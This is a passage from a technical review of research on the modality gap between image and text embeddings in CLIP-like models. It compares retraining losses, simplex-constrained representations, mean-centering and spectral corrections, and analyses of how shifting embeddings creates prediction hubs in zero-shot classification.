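| COCO | Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 73.2% | 13.0 |
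| COCO | New losses | 0.03 | 70.3% | 23.6 |
| MSR-VTT | Learned temperature | 0.29 | 34.2% | 23.3 |
| MSR-VTT | Fixed temperature | 0.19 | 34.8% | 31.3 |
| MSR-VTT | New losses | 0.07 | 32.8% | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned temperature | 0.86 | 82.0% | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed temperature | 0.14 | 82.1% | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | New losses | 0.09 | 82.4% | 67.9 |

The COCO models pair a large image encoder, EVA-CLIP ViT-G, with the language model BERT. The MSR-VTT models also have an audio encoder, because that dataset's 10,000 captioned video clips include sound. The CIFAR-10 models use two ResNet-50 encoders, and their only texts are the ten class names.

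Clustering improved on all three datasets, but not in proportion to how much the gap shrank. On COCO, fixing the temperature removed three quarters of the gap and left the V-measure unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell by about 90% and the V-measure rose by less than a point. Retrieval on COCO got worse by 4.3 points, although the paper describes it as barely affected.

In an ablation on smaller COCO models with ResNet-50 encoders, including the uniformity term raised top-1 caption-to-image retrieval from 30.9% to 37.5%, while the gap went from 0.08 to 0.09.

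The best evidence that the gap itself affects clustering comes from an experiment without retraining. The researchers took a standard model trained on MSR-VTT and shifted its finished embeddings to vary the size of the gap. Closing the gap raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and hardly changed retrieval. Because the model and its training stayed the same, the shift must have caused the gain. This gain is about twice what the new losses achieved on that dataset, which suggests that clustering may not need retraining.

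The improvement from retraining also shrank on new data. The researchers tested the COCO models on ten categories from Open Images, another collection of labelled photographs. The V-measure was 16.7 with CLIP's loss and 17.2 with the new losses, and the new losses cut the gap only from 0.46 to 0.31.

They also trained captioning models with each loss, including the one from *It's Not a Modality Gap*. On MSR-VTT, that loss reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.09 but lowered CIDEr from 63.6 to 53.8. The centroids were close, but matching pairs were poorly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.07. With the losses from Grassucci and colleagues, the average was 0.53 and CIDEr rose slightly to 64.4.

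### Replacing the sphere

The methods described so far keep embeddings on a sphere. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, move them to the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to one. They argue that cosine similarity leaves too much freedom because rotating or reflecting the space doesn't change the similarities. This is a weak explanation for the gap, because similarities stay the same only if both modalities are rotated or reflected together, which also leaves the distance between their centroids unchanged.

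They froze two trained models, FLAVA for images and text and LAION-CLAP for sound and text, and added a small trainable network that both modalities share. (The paper calls this an adapter, but it doesn't feed a language model.) A softmax function turns the network's output into a vector $p$ on the simplex, and the model scores a pair by the negative of the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|p_k-q_k|$$

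Training took 200,000 steps with batches of 64 and changed fewer than 1% of the parameters. The comparison models have the same small networks but keep their outputs on the sphere, which makes this the best-controlled of the retraining studies. The image and text comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the simplex versions also received inputs that hadn't been rescaled to length one.

The table gives results on COCO. The relative gap is the distance between centroids divided by the typical distance of an embedding from its own centroid. The search scores (NDCG@10) run from 0 to 1 and are higher when correct results appear nearer the top of the first ten.

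| Added network | Output | Centroid distance | Relative gap | Image search | Caption search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sphere | 0.810 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0.529 |
| Linear | Sphere | 0.647 | 0.732 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Linear | Simplex | 0.021 | 0.475 | 0.691 | 0.593 |
| Two-layer | Sphere | 0.411 | 0.438 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| Two-layer | Simplex | 0.012 | 0.239 | 0.686 | 0.606 |

The paper's main claim is that the simplex reduces the distance between centroids by 97 to 99% compared with the frozen models. Much of this reduction comes from the change of scale. Two vectors on the simplex that are each spread evenly over 500 of 1,000 coordinates, with no coordinates in common, have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, but a Euclidean distance of only about 0.06. Unrelated vectors on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

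Gupta and colleagues reply that their embeddings concentrate on so few coordinates that typical distances stop shrinking as dimensions are added. But their formula and estimates for 1,024 dimensions give a typical distance of about 0.18, roughly an eighth of that on the sphere. The relative gap corrects for these smaller distances. For the linear network on COCO, the relative gap fell by 35% when the output moved to the simplex, while the uncorrected distance fell by 97%. For the two-layer network on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the relative gap rose from 0.277 to 0.324.

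On COCO and Flickr30k, networks with spherical outputs retrieved images and text at least as well as those with simplex outputs, so the improvement over the frozen model came mainly from the added training. Results for sound were more mixed. On SoundDescs, a larger attention-based network scored 0.46 in both directions with spherical outputs, while a similar one with simplex outputs scored about 0.54. The simplex may help some models with sound retrieval.

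### What exact alignment would discard

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-modal Representation Learning*, had already argued that perfect alignment can make predictions worse. Suppose a model has to predict a label $Y$ from an image $X_V$ and a text $X_T$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. If every image has exactly the same embedding $Z$ as its text, then either input alone is enough to compute $Z$, and therefore

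$$I(Z;Y)\le\min\{I(X_V;Y),\,I(X_T;Y)\}.$$

The two inputs together contain at least as much information about the label as the more informative one does. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is therefore higher with aligned embeddings than with the original inputs, by at least

$$\Delta=|I(X_V;Y)-I(X_T;Y)|.$$

For example, a model might have to say whether the dog in a photograph captioned "my dog Max" is black or brown. If both colours are equally common and the caption gives no hint, $\Delta$ is $\log 2$, and a model using perfectly aligned embeddings can do no better than guessing.

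*Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves a related trade-off for models trained jointly on alignment and prediction. Under its assumptions, the best compromise minimises neither the alignment loss nor the prediction loss for the modality with extra information.

One reply is that closing the gap usually means much less than perfect alignment. Subtracting a constant offset loses no information, because adding it back restores the original embeddings. The retrained models are also far from exact alignment. Their average cosines on COCO are 0.67 for AlignCLIP and 0.77 for Grassucci and colleagues' model, or angles of about 48 and 40 degrees. But Jiang and colleagues add that their proof also holds under a weaker condition than exact alignment, so partial alignment may not avoid the drawback entirely.

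*Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) attributes the misalignment between modalities to information that only one modality has, which contrastive training allows that modality's encoder to keep. It proposes removing this information with an information bottleneck, which limits what a representation retains. This makes sense for matching pictures with captions, but it could hurt any task that depends on details the captions leave out.

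The retraining studies offer some evidence that such losses are small. Grassucci and colleagues trained classifiers on the features of one modality at a time to sort MSR-VTT clips into 20 categories, and accuracy was about the same with and without their new loss functions. AlignCLIP's image embeddings even became better for recognising flower species and car models, which captions often don't name. But sorting clips into 20 broad categories is an easy test, and AlignCLIP's extra supervision could hide a loss caused by alignment. A more direct test would train probes on image embeddings for details missing from the captions, such as the colour of an unmentioned object, and compare models that differ only in how closely their pairs align.

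## Moving embeddings after training, 2025 to 2026

Instead of retraining a model, researchers can move the embeddings it produces, which takes less compute. In 2025, two groups tried this on mixed retrieval, where a search ranks images and texts together and the harm from the gap is easiest to see.

### What the gap costs an image in a mixed pool

The idealised geometry from "The dispute over the gap's causes, 2023 to 2026" gives a rough size for the harm. Every image has the component $a$ along one shared direction, and every text has $-a$. For a text query, this direction adds $(-a)(-a)=a^2$ to the similarity with any text and $-a^2$ to the similarity with any image. If a text and an image are equally relevant, the text therefore scores higher by

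$$a^2-(-a^2)=2a^2.$$

With centroids 0.82 apart, $a$ is 0.41 and the advantage is $2\times0.41^2\approx0.34$. The rest of the similarity comes from the embeddings' content, scaled by $1-a^2\approx0.83$. For a text query, an image can outrank a text only if the cosine between its content and the query's is at least 0.40 higher than the text's. Image queries favour other images by the same amount.

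Li and colleagues give examples of this bias. For the query "A woman in a room with a cat", CLIP's top result was a written description of a kitchen, with a cosine similarity of 0.50. A description of a hot dog came third and one of a pizza came fifth. The correct document, which paired a photograph of a woman holding a cat with a description of the photograph, wasn't in the top five.

Li and colleagues measured the effect by replacing a growing share of the documents in text collections with screenshots of the same text. The content stayed the same, so a model without a gap should do equally well at every share. CLIP's search score (NDCG@10) was 0.22 when all the documents were texts, fell to 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, and rose to 0.36 when all of them were. CLIP could evidently read the screenshots, but it did badly at 99% because the few remaining texts ranked at the top whether or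 not they were relevant. When Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a similarity of zero, which pushes it below the texts, they got nearly the same curve.

### Subtracting the means

GR-CLIP (for "gap-removed") corrects the modality gap by subtracting one mean from the embeddings of image documents and another from those of text documents, as in ordinary mean-centering. It adds a third mean for queries, because they are usually shorter than documents and often take the form of questions. A document with both a picture and text gets the weighted average of its two centred embeddings. Each mean comes from about 10,000 examples, so the correction takes almost no compute.

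Li and colleagues tested it on MixBench, a benchmark they built from four datasets: Wikipedia pages, COCO, news photographs, and OVEN, where each query is a photograph with a question about what it shows. A third of the documents are images, a third are text, and a third combine the two. The table gives NDCG@10. VLM2Vec, the strongest competitor, turns a generative model into an embedding model and needs about 75 times as much computing.

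| Model | Wikipedia | COCO | OVEN | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.505 | 0.426 | 0.389 | 0.596 | 0.479 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, centred | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.754 | 0.631 |
| SigLIP | 0.546 | 0.327 | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.408 |
| SigLIP, centred | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.532 | 0.769 | 0.672 |
| VLM2Vec (Qwen) | 0.632 | 0.753 | 0.412 | 0.734 | 0.633 |

The average gain was 26 points for SigLIP and between 9 and 15 for the four CLIP and OpenCLIP models. Every model improved on every dataset. Centred SigLIP beats VLM2Vec by four points on average, but centred CLIP only ties with it, so the comparison is closer than the headline result suggests. However, VLM2Vec has an unfair advantage on COCO, which was part of its training data.

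The means were computed from the training portions of the same datasets that make up the benchmark, with a separate mean for OVEN's queries. This doesn't leak any test answers, but it also doesn't show how well the means would work on a different kind of collection. The pools are also small, at about 1,000 to 4,400 documents. The benchmark also lacks a baseline that ranks images and texts separately and then merges the lists, which a search engine could do to avoid the bias without changing the embeddings.

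The gain in mixed retrieval seems reliable. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that the same kind of centering raised NDCG@10 by an average of 0.169 across 16 mixed-retrieval settings and hardly changed standard retrieval. Li and colleagues also saw the drop and the recovery in models that match text to video or sound.

One of their results needs a different explanation. They built pools in which every document had both a picture and a text, so no document had an advantage from its modality. With the original embeddings, averaging the two usually did no better than using the picture or the text alone. After centering, the average did better than either. But in the idealised geometry, an equal-weight average of an image and a text already cancels the offset, so the ranking is the same as it would be without a gap. Centering also removes whatever the two centroids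 have in common, which is present in every embedding and carries no information about content. Removing this shared component may explain the improvement.

### New coordinates from image-text similarities

In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) measured the same bias by pooling 2,500 images with their 2,500 captions. When they searched with an image from COCO, the highest-ranked text came at position 2,474 on average for CLIP and 2,500 for SigLIP, behind practically every image in the pool.

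Their better method discards the original positions and computes new ones from image-text similarities alone. It treats the pool as a graph in which each image has a link to each text, weighted by their similarity $w_{ij}$. Images have no links to other images, nor texts to other texts. The method then looks for coordinates $f$ that keep

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2$$

small, under constraints that stop all the points from landing in the same place. A large weight makes it costly to put an image and a text far apart. Two images end up close together if they are similar to the same texts. The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights, and Role and colleagues keep 20, 60 or 120 of them as the new coordinates. Similarities within a modality never enter the calculation, so they can't give either modality an advantage.

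The second method, optimal transport, looks for the way to move the cloud of image embeddings onto the cloud of text embeddings with the least total movement. An added penalty makes similar images move in similar ways. Role and colleagues learned this mapping from 5,000 other COCO pairs, then applied it to both test sets. The table shows how often an image's own caption appeared among the first 20 results. LLM2CLIP is a version of CLIP with a large language model as its text encoder, and Conceptual Captions is a collection of web images and their descriptions.

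| Model | COCO: original | Transport | Spectral (60) | Conceptual Captions: original | Transport | Spectral (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 26% | 68% | 0% | 25% | 68% |
| SigLIP | 0% | 18% | 79% | 0% | 30% | 74% |
| LLM2CLIP | 8% | 46% | 85% | 58% | 48% | 94% |

The spectral coordinates did far better in every case. Transport even hurt LLM2CLIP on Conceptual Captions, where its original bias was mild and the mapping came from a different dataset.

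The spectral method has a practical drawback that these scores don't reflect. It gives coordinates only to items in the graph, which here included the query images. A search engine would have to place each new query either by recomputing the eigenvectors, which is slow for a large pool, or by an approximation that Role and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't compare the method with mean-centering, which subtracts each modality's mean. Their control was ordinary principal component analysis, which keeps the directions where the embeddings vary most. It didn't help, as one would expect when the separation between the modalities is one of those directions. The experiment therefore shows that the spectral method improves on the unmodified embeddings, but it doesn't show whether the method improves on mean-centering.

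### Closing the gap to make predictions more stable

Chowers and colleagues argue that the gap also harms standard retrieval and zero-shot classification by making predictions more sensitive to small errors in the embeddings. They define robustness as the probability that adding noise to the candidates leaves a query's nearest neighbour unchanged.

Suppose $x$ is an image embedding, $y_j$ is the text embedding of a class name, and $n_j$ is the noise added to it. The squared distance between them becomes

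$$\|x-y_j-n_j\|^2=\|x-y_j\|^2-2\,(x-y_j)\cdot n_j+\|n_j\|^2.$$

Because of the middle term, a given amount of noise changes the comparison more when the image is further from the texts. For CLIP on COCO, an image is about 1.18 from its caption, and removing the constant offset reduces this to about 0.85. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the random part of the middle term should then shrink by a little over a quarter. The whole reduction comes from noise along the gap, which is only one direction out of hundreds, but one along which the images are far from the texts.

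The correction by Chowers and colleagues moves the texts towards the images without changing how the texts rank for any image. A plain shift along the gap vector would favour some texts over others, because real texts differ slightly along that vector. They therefore first remove from the gap vector every direction in which the texts vary. Moving all the texts along the remaining vector changes their squared distances from a given image by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the nearest. Accuracy without noise was unchanged in their experiments, but the construction guarantees this result, so it isn't separate evidence.

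The method can close more of the gap when the texts vary in fewer directions. Ten class names vary in at most nine directions, which can leave most of the gap vector available for the shift. A thousand class names can vary in all 512 dimensions of a small CLIP model, which leaves no direction for the shift. For such cases, Chowers and colleagues offer a looser version that also shifts along directions in which the texts vary only slightly. This closes more of the gap but can lower accuracy.

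They tested the method with three kinds of disturbance:

- **Random noise.** They added normally distributed noise to the text embeddings 100 times at each gap size. Predictions became steadily more stable as the gap closed, and less stable as it widened, in several models. This held for zero-shot classification and for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.
- **Quantisation.** Storing embeddings with fewer bits means rounding each number to one of a limited set of values. Closing the gap first made several CLIP models more stable under rounding.
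- **Rephrasing.** For A-OKVQA, they replaced the correct answer with another accepted answer and the wrong answers with random ones. Accuracy under these changes rose as the gap closed.

The paper plots these gains but doesn't state their size in the text. The first result matches the theory and seems reliable, though a stable prediction can still be wrong. The quantisation test was unusually coarse because it spread the allowed values from −3 to 3, while a typical coordinate of a 512-dimensional embedding of length one is about 0.04. With 256 values, neighbouring ones would be about 0.02 apart. A system that fitted the range to the data would make much smaller rounding errors, so there would be less error for closing the gap to protect against.

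The rephrasing result is the most relevant to users and the hardest to interpret. Chowers and colleagues report that rephrasing hardly moves texts along the gap, and they accept that their theory doesn't cover this case. If the new answers didn't differ at all along the direction of the shift, moving them all by the same amount couldn't change their ranking, and accuracy would have stayed the same. The improvement must therefore come from differences along that direction. The shift raises the scores of some answers relative to others, whatever the image, and in this test it happened to favour the right ones. This effect is different from stability, and it could lower accuracy on other questions.

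### Whether CLIP can compare images with images

Shifting all the image embeddings by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged, so closing the modality gap this way won't fix CLIP if it is bad at comparing images with each other. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that it is, because its training compares images only with texts. Two captions equally close to the same image can be close to each other or far apart, and no term in the loss compares them. The same applies to two images with the same caption. Mistretta and colleagues call this intra-modal misalignment.

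If they are right, searching for similar images should work better when the query image is represented by a text embedding. They convert the query image using textual inversion, with both encoders frozen. The text encoder receives the words "a photo of" followed by a made-up word, which is a vector of adjustable numbers. An optimiser changes these numbers until the text embedding is as similar as possible to the query image's embedding. The search then uses the text embedding instead of the image embedding.

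Mistretta and colleagues tested this on 15 image datasets and scored the results by mean average precision, which is 100 when all the correct images come first. Textual inversion raised the average from 52.0 to 55.3 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 55.5 to 58.3 for SigLIP, and three other models gained two to three points. The reverse method, which turns a text query into an artificial image, improved searches for captions by two to four points on average.

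They also ran three checks on the explanation. In zero-shot classification, which already compares images with texts, using the same inverted embeddings in place of the images lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy from 72.2% to 68.4%, so inversion doesn't improve embeddings in general. With SLIP, a model whose training also compares different versions of the same image, inversion made almost no difference to image search (35.1 and 35.3 for the smaller model). After fine-tuning at a temperature of 1, which closed the gap, inversion made image search worse. But that model was much worse at image search even before inversion (27.0 on five datasets, compared with 39.3 for a model fine-tuned at CLIP's usual temperature), so closing the gap had not made it better at comparing images.

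Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the argument and the evidence. They point out that training compares each image with a great many texts. In a space with $d$ dimensions, an image's similarities with $d$ texts that point in independent directions are enough to calculate its embedding. If the rows of $X$ are the image embeddings, the rows of $Y$ are $d$ such text embeddings, and $S$ contains their similarities, then

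$$S=YX^\top \quad\text{and therefore}\quad X^\top=Y^{-1}S.$$

The image-text similarities determine the image-image similarities. The first derivation of this result assumes that the text embeddings are known. Without that assumption, one could double every image embedding's coordinate along some direction and halve every text embedding's, which would change the image-image similarities but not the image-text similarities. Herzog and Wang rule this out with a second derivation, which uses the fact that all embeddings have length one.

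The derivations counter the claim that two points can move freely around a third, but they prove less than Herzog and Wang suggest. Many sets of image-text similarities give an equally low loss, and each set produces different distances between images. The similarities also don't make those distances good just by determining them.

Herzog and Wang's experiments are stronger. The first repeats a test from *Cross the Gap* in which CLIP was given a picture of a cat or dog and did surprisingly badly at finding other pictures of the same animal. They added two models from the DINO family, which learn from images alone, so a lack of image-image training can't explain the DINO scores. CLIP scored 87.1, and the DINO models scored 81.8 and 84.3. Herzog and Wang blame the task, because a single picture doesn't show which feature to match. A picture of a cat on a sofa resembles pictures of other cats,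 but it also resembles a picture of a dog on a sofa. With 16 example pictures of each animal, CLIP classified 99.7% of the images correctly.

They suggest that textual inversion works for a similar reason. One made-up word can't hold everything in an image, so it keeps mainly the most prominent thing, which is usually what the dataset's labels name. To test this, they embedded the ImageNet class names, found the main directions in which those embeddings vary, and kept only the parts of the image embeddings that lie along the first half of these directions. Comparing the resulting image embeddings with each other produced the same effect without converting anything to text. The table gives the mean average precision over 13 datasets.

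| Model | Image-image training | Original | Textual inversion | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

The projection beat inversion for every model and dataset, except for SigLIP on a dataset of Paris landmarks. It helped SigLIP2 as much as SigLIP, even though SigLIP2's training includes an image-only objective. As expected, it hurt retrieval when the labels weren't about the main object. On photographs taken from cars, retrieval by weather fell by 2.3 points and retrieval by time of day by 1.0.

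This makes it hard to treat the gains from inversion as evidence of misalignment, but two results fit the new explanation less well. If inversion helps by reducing an image to its main subject, it should also help SLIP. It didn't, even though the projection raised SLIP's score by almost four points. The second result comes from a set of photographs of Oxford landmarks, which Herzog and Wang describe as designed for unambiguous retrieval. If ambiguity were the main problem, CLIP should do comparatively well on them, but CLIP ViT-L/14 reached only 64.5 even with the projection, while DINOv3 scored 91.4. This doesn't establish misalignment either, because DINOv3 differs from CLIP in its data and design as well as its loss. SigLIP2 scored only about two points higher than SigLIP on the same photographs, which suggests that adding image-image training isn't enough to match DINOv3.

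Herzog and Wang say their experiments show that the earlier evidence doesn't establish misalignment, but don't rule misalignment out. The practical part of the original claim still holds, since plain cosine similarity between two CLIP image embeddings is a poor way to find pictures of the same kind of thing, and both methods improve on it. Testing the claim about the cause would require comparing models trained on the same data that differ only in whether the loss compares images with images, and neither paper includes that test. Sharma and Saxena still describe the question as contested.

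## When closing the gap helps and when it harms, as tested in 2026

Chowers and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that the gap has at most a weak effect on model performance. The comparison of 98 trained models supports this conclusion. But a weak average effect can result from strong effects that cancel out. Two studies from September 2026 looked for such effects by moving the embeddings of trained models by known amounts, so that the researchers could calculate why predictions changed.

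### A bonus that depends on the class

Liang and colleagues had found that a smaller gap helped on some datasets and a larger one on others. To explain this kind of result, Sato and colleagues write out the score of an image $x$ for a class with prototype $t_c$ after the same shift:

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the gap vector and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift, with the two centroids coinciding at $\alpha=0.5$. The terms $\alpha\,x\cdot g$ and $\alpha^2\|g\|^2$ are the same for every class, so they can't change which class scores highest. The term $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ varies by class but not by image, so it adds a fixed amount $\alpha b_c$ to each class's score, where $b_c=-g\cdot t_c$.

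Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.250 for "dog" and 0.240 for "wolf". If the shift adds 0.15 to "dog" and 0.17 to "wolf", the new scores are 0.400 and 0.410. The two modalities are now closer together, but the photograph is wrongly labeled "wolf".

The same thing happens to every photograph on which "dog" led "wolf" by less than 0.02. If any of these photographs show wolves, the model now gets them right. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether more of the affected photographs show wolves or dogs.

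After the shift, the researchers also rescale every embedding to length one, a step the formula leaves out. This probably strengthens the effect. A prototype with a large bonus points away from the images, so adding $\alpha g$ leaves it shorter than the others. Stretching it back to length one then raises its score further, as long as the score is positive.

### Where the predictions go

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32: Caltech101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD (textures), EuroSAT, FGVC-Aircraft, Flowers102, Food-101, ImageNet and Oxford-IIIT Pet. They tried 21 values of $\alpha$, from −0.5 to 0.5. As the gap shrank, average accuracy rose a little and then fell. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it was 15.1 percentage points below the original model's.

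At that setting, they compared each class's bonus $b_c$ with the number of images the model assigned to the class. The rank correlation averaged 0.743 over the ten datasets and ranged from 0.570 for aircraft to 0.891 for CIFAR-10. The correlation was higher with the increase in that number (0.804) and similar with the number of previously correct images that were wrongly moved to the class (0.778). Calculating $b_c$ requires no labels or predictions, so this is good evidence that the bonus determines which classes gain predictions.

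Sato and colleagues use "prediction hub" to mean a class that receives too many predictions. The table shows how many predictions changed across all ten datasets at the shift sizes with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Shift | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Share of correct-to-wrong changes going to five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1,556 | 3,487 | 39.1% |
| Lowest accuracy | 33,804 | 5,238 | 67.2% |

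The last column is an average over the datasets, two of which have only ten classes. In those two, five classes would receive half of the errors even if the errors were spread evenly. Still, the number of classes can't explain the increase from 39.1% to 67.2%, because it is the same in both rows.

In a further test, the researchers subtracted $\alpha b_c$ from each class's score after the shift at 0.5. On all ten datasets, predictions became less concentrated, and in most cases accuracy partly recovered. They present this as causal evidence that the bonus creates hubs. Without rescaling, however, subtracting the bonus would restore the original ranking exactly, so some recovery was certain. The fact that recovery was only partial is more informative, because it suggests that rescaling causes much of the damage.

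The problem persists in larger models. CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 10.5 points on average at a shift of 0.5, and 22.0 points on ImageNet. Longer class descriptions from a language model didn't help on CIFAR-100, the only dataset they were tested on. A scoring rule called CSLS, which penalises a class for being very similar to its ten nearest images, cut the average loss for the smaller CLIP model from 15.1 to 7.4 points.

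### Retests of CLIP-Refine and AlignCLIP

CLIP-Refine and AlignCLIP reduce the gap through training, and in these tests they kept accuracy steady or improved it. Sato and colleagues evaluated a series of CLIP-Refine checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) on the same ten datasets. The best checkpoint corrected 6,430 wrong answers but got 3,547 previously correct ones wrong. The worst had a net loss of only 336 correct answers.

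To compare these checkpoints with the simple shift, the researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each model spreads its predictions over the classes. It is 0 if every class receives the same number of predictions and close to 1 if a few of many classes receive nearly all of them. Within a dataset, the coefficient's correlation with accuracy averaged −0.922 across shift sizes and −0.485 across CLIP-Refine checkpoints.

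The negative correlation between accuracy and the Gini coefficient comes partly from how the measure is defined. If every class in a dataset has the same number of images, a perfect classifier has a Gini coefficient of 0, so almost any error raises it. Caltech101, whose class sizes are very unequal, was the only dataset where CLIP-Refine's accuracy rose along with the Gini coefficient. Dividing each class's predictions by its true frequency changed the correlation there from +0.799 to −0.979.

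Sato and colleagues state that their evidence for trained corrections is only correlational. Training changes the encoders, so the bonus formula doesn't apply. Concentrated predictions can be a warning sign in such a model, but they don't show what caused a loss of accuracy. The evidence for AlignCLIP is even weaker because it has only one public checkpoint. The correlation of −0.701 is based on 20 points from ten datasets, so it mostly reflects differences between easy and hard datasets.

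### One direction and four corrections

Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification. Sharma and Saxena compared classification with standard and mixed retrieval, using three CLIP and two SigLIP encoders. For each dataset, they pooled the image and text embeddings and found the direction $v$ along which they varied most. This direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centroids in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset.

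They found that the gap is the largest source of variation in the pooled embeddings. Position along $v$ distinguished images from texts perfectly, while position along the direction with the next-largest variation did so poorly or not at all. They also describe the separation between centroids as approximately one-dimensional, but this is true by definition because the vector from one centroid to the other always has a single direction.

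Papers use "removing the gap" for several operations, and Sharma and Saxena compare four of them. In the table, $z$ is an embedding, $\bar z$ is the centroid of its modality, and $z\cdot v$ is the embedding's coordinate along $v$.

| Correction | New embedding | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | $z-(\bar z\cdot v)\,v$ | The modality's average coordinate along $v$ |
| Projection | $z_\perp=z-(z\cdot v)\,v$ | Each embedding's whole coordinate along $v$ |
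| Projection with rescaling | $z_\perp/\|z_\perp\|$ | The same coordinate, and differences in the remaining length |
| Full mean-centering | $(z-\bar z)/\|z-\bar z\|$ | The whole centroid, in every direction |

To see what each correction does to a score, they split an image's coordinate along $v$ into the average for images, $\bar\beta_x$, and the image's own deviation, $r_x$. They do the same for texts, with $\bar\beta_t$ and $r_t$. The similarity is then

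$$x\cdot t=x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\bar\beta_x\bar\beta_t+\bar\beta_x r_t+\bar\beta_t r_x+r_x r_t.$$

When one image is compared with many texts, $\bar\beta_x\bar\beta_t$ and $\bar\beta_t r_x$ are the same for every text and don't affect the ranking. Most of the gap's effect on the ranking comes from $\bar\beta_x r_t$. With centroids 0.82 apart and equally far from zero along $v$, $\bar\beta_x$ is 0.41. A text that lies 0.03 closer to the images than the average text then gains about 0.012 in similarity, and one that lies 0.03 further away loses as much. The difference between these two texts, about 0.025, is larger than the lead of "dog" over "wolf" in the example. The last term, $r_x r_t$, would be less than 0.001 for an image that also deviates by 0.03 from its average.

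Offset subtraction and projection both remove $\bar\beta_x r_t$. They differ only in whether they keep the tiny last term, and as expected, they give nearly the same results. The next table gives the average change from the original embeddings. Sharma and Saxena estimated the directions and centroids on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, using five random splits. Classification used 15 combinations of encoder and dataset, and each kind of retrieval used 16 configurations.

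| Correction | Classification accuracy (points) | Standard retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Projection | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Projection with rescaling | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Full mean-centering | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Mean recall is the share of queries with a correct result in the top one, five and ten places, averaged over those three cutoffs. All four corrections helped mixed retrieval and hurt standard retrieval, so the task matters more than the choice of correction for retrieval. In classification, accuracy rises or falls depending on the correction.

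### Why centering helps classification

Offset subtraction changed 27.07% of all predictions, but average accuracy fell only from 60.71% to 58.65%. The model went from right to wrong on 7.82% of images and from wrong to right on 5.76%. On another 13.5%, it swapped one wrong label for another.

This correction gives each class the same kind of bonus as the shift that Sato and colleagues studied. If the centroids lie equally far from zero along $v$, the bonus is also the same size as for a shift of 0.5. Yet Sato and colleagues, who rescaled the embeddings after shifting them, measured a loss of 15.1 points. In Sharma and Saxena's comparison, rescaling increases the loss from 2.13 points to 9.14. The encoders and some of the datasets differ, but both studies suggest that moving the embeddings is much less harmful than rescaling them afterwards.

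Mean-centering also rescales, yet it improved average accuracy. The bonus formula suggests a reason. The gap vector is the image centroid $\bar x$ minus the text centroid $\bar y$, so the bonus has two parts:

$$b_c=\bar y\cdot t_c-\bar x\cdot t_c$$

The part $-\bar x\cdot t_c$ lowers a class's score by its average score over all images. That makes sense, because it offsets the advantage of a class that scores highly on every picture. The part $\bar y\cdot t_c$ rewards a class for having a name close to the average class name, which is no reason to prefer it. Before rescaling, mean-centering gives

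$$(x-\bar x)\cdot(t_c-\bar y)=x\cdot t_c-\bar x\cdot t_c+\text{terms that are the same for every class},$$

so it applies only the useful part.

Mean-centering isn't a safe choice for classification, despite the average gain of 2.47 points. When Sato and colleagues centred CLIP's original embeddings, the effect ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on Flowers102 to a gain of 4.1 on EuroSAT. With the generic prompt "a photo of a", EuroSAT gained 15.3 points. EuroSAT is one of Sharma and Saxena's five datasets, so a gain of that size would raise their average by about 3 points even if the other four didn't change. Liu and colleagues also found that mean-centering lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points.

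### Why rescaling hurts standard retrieval

All embeddings start with length one, but projection shortens them by different amounts. An embedding with coordinate $\beta$ along $v$ has length $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ after projection, so a text with a coordinate of −0.45 has length 0.893, and one with −0.35 has length 0.937. If both then have a similarity of 0.45 with the query, rescaling them to length one divides by these lengths and gives 0.504 and 0.480. The text further from the images now scores 0.024 higher, for a reason unrelated to its content. Projection had already removed the penalty for being far from the images, so rescaling shifts the ranking further in favor of distant texts.

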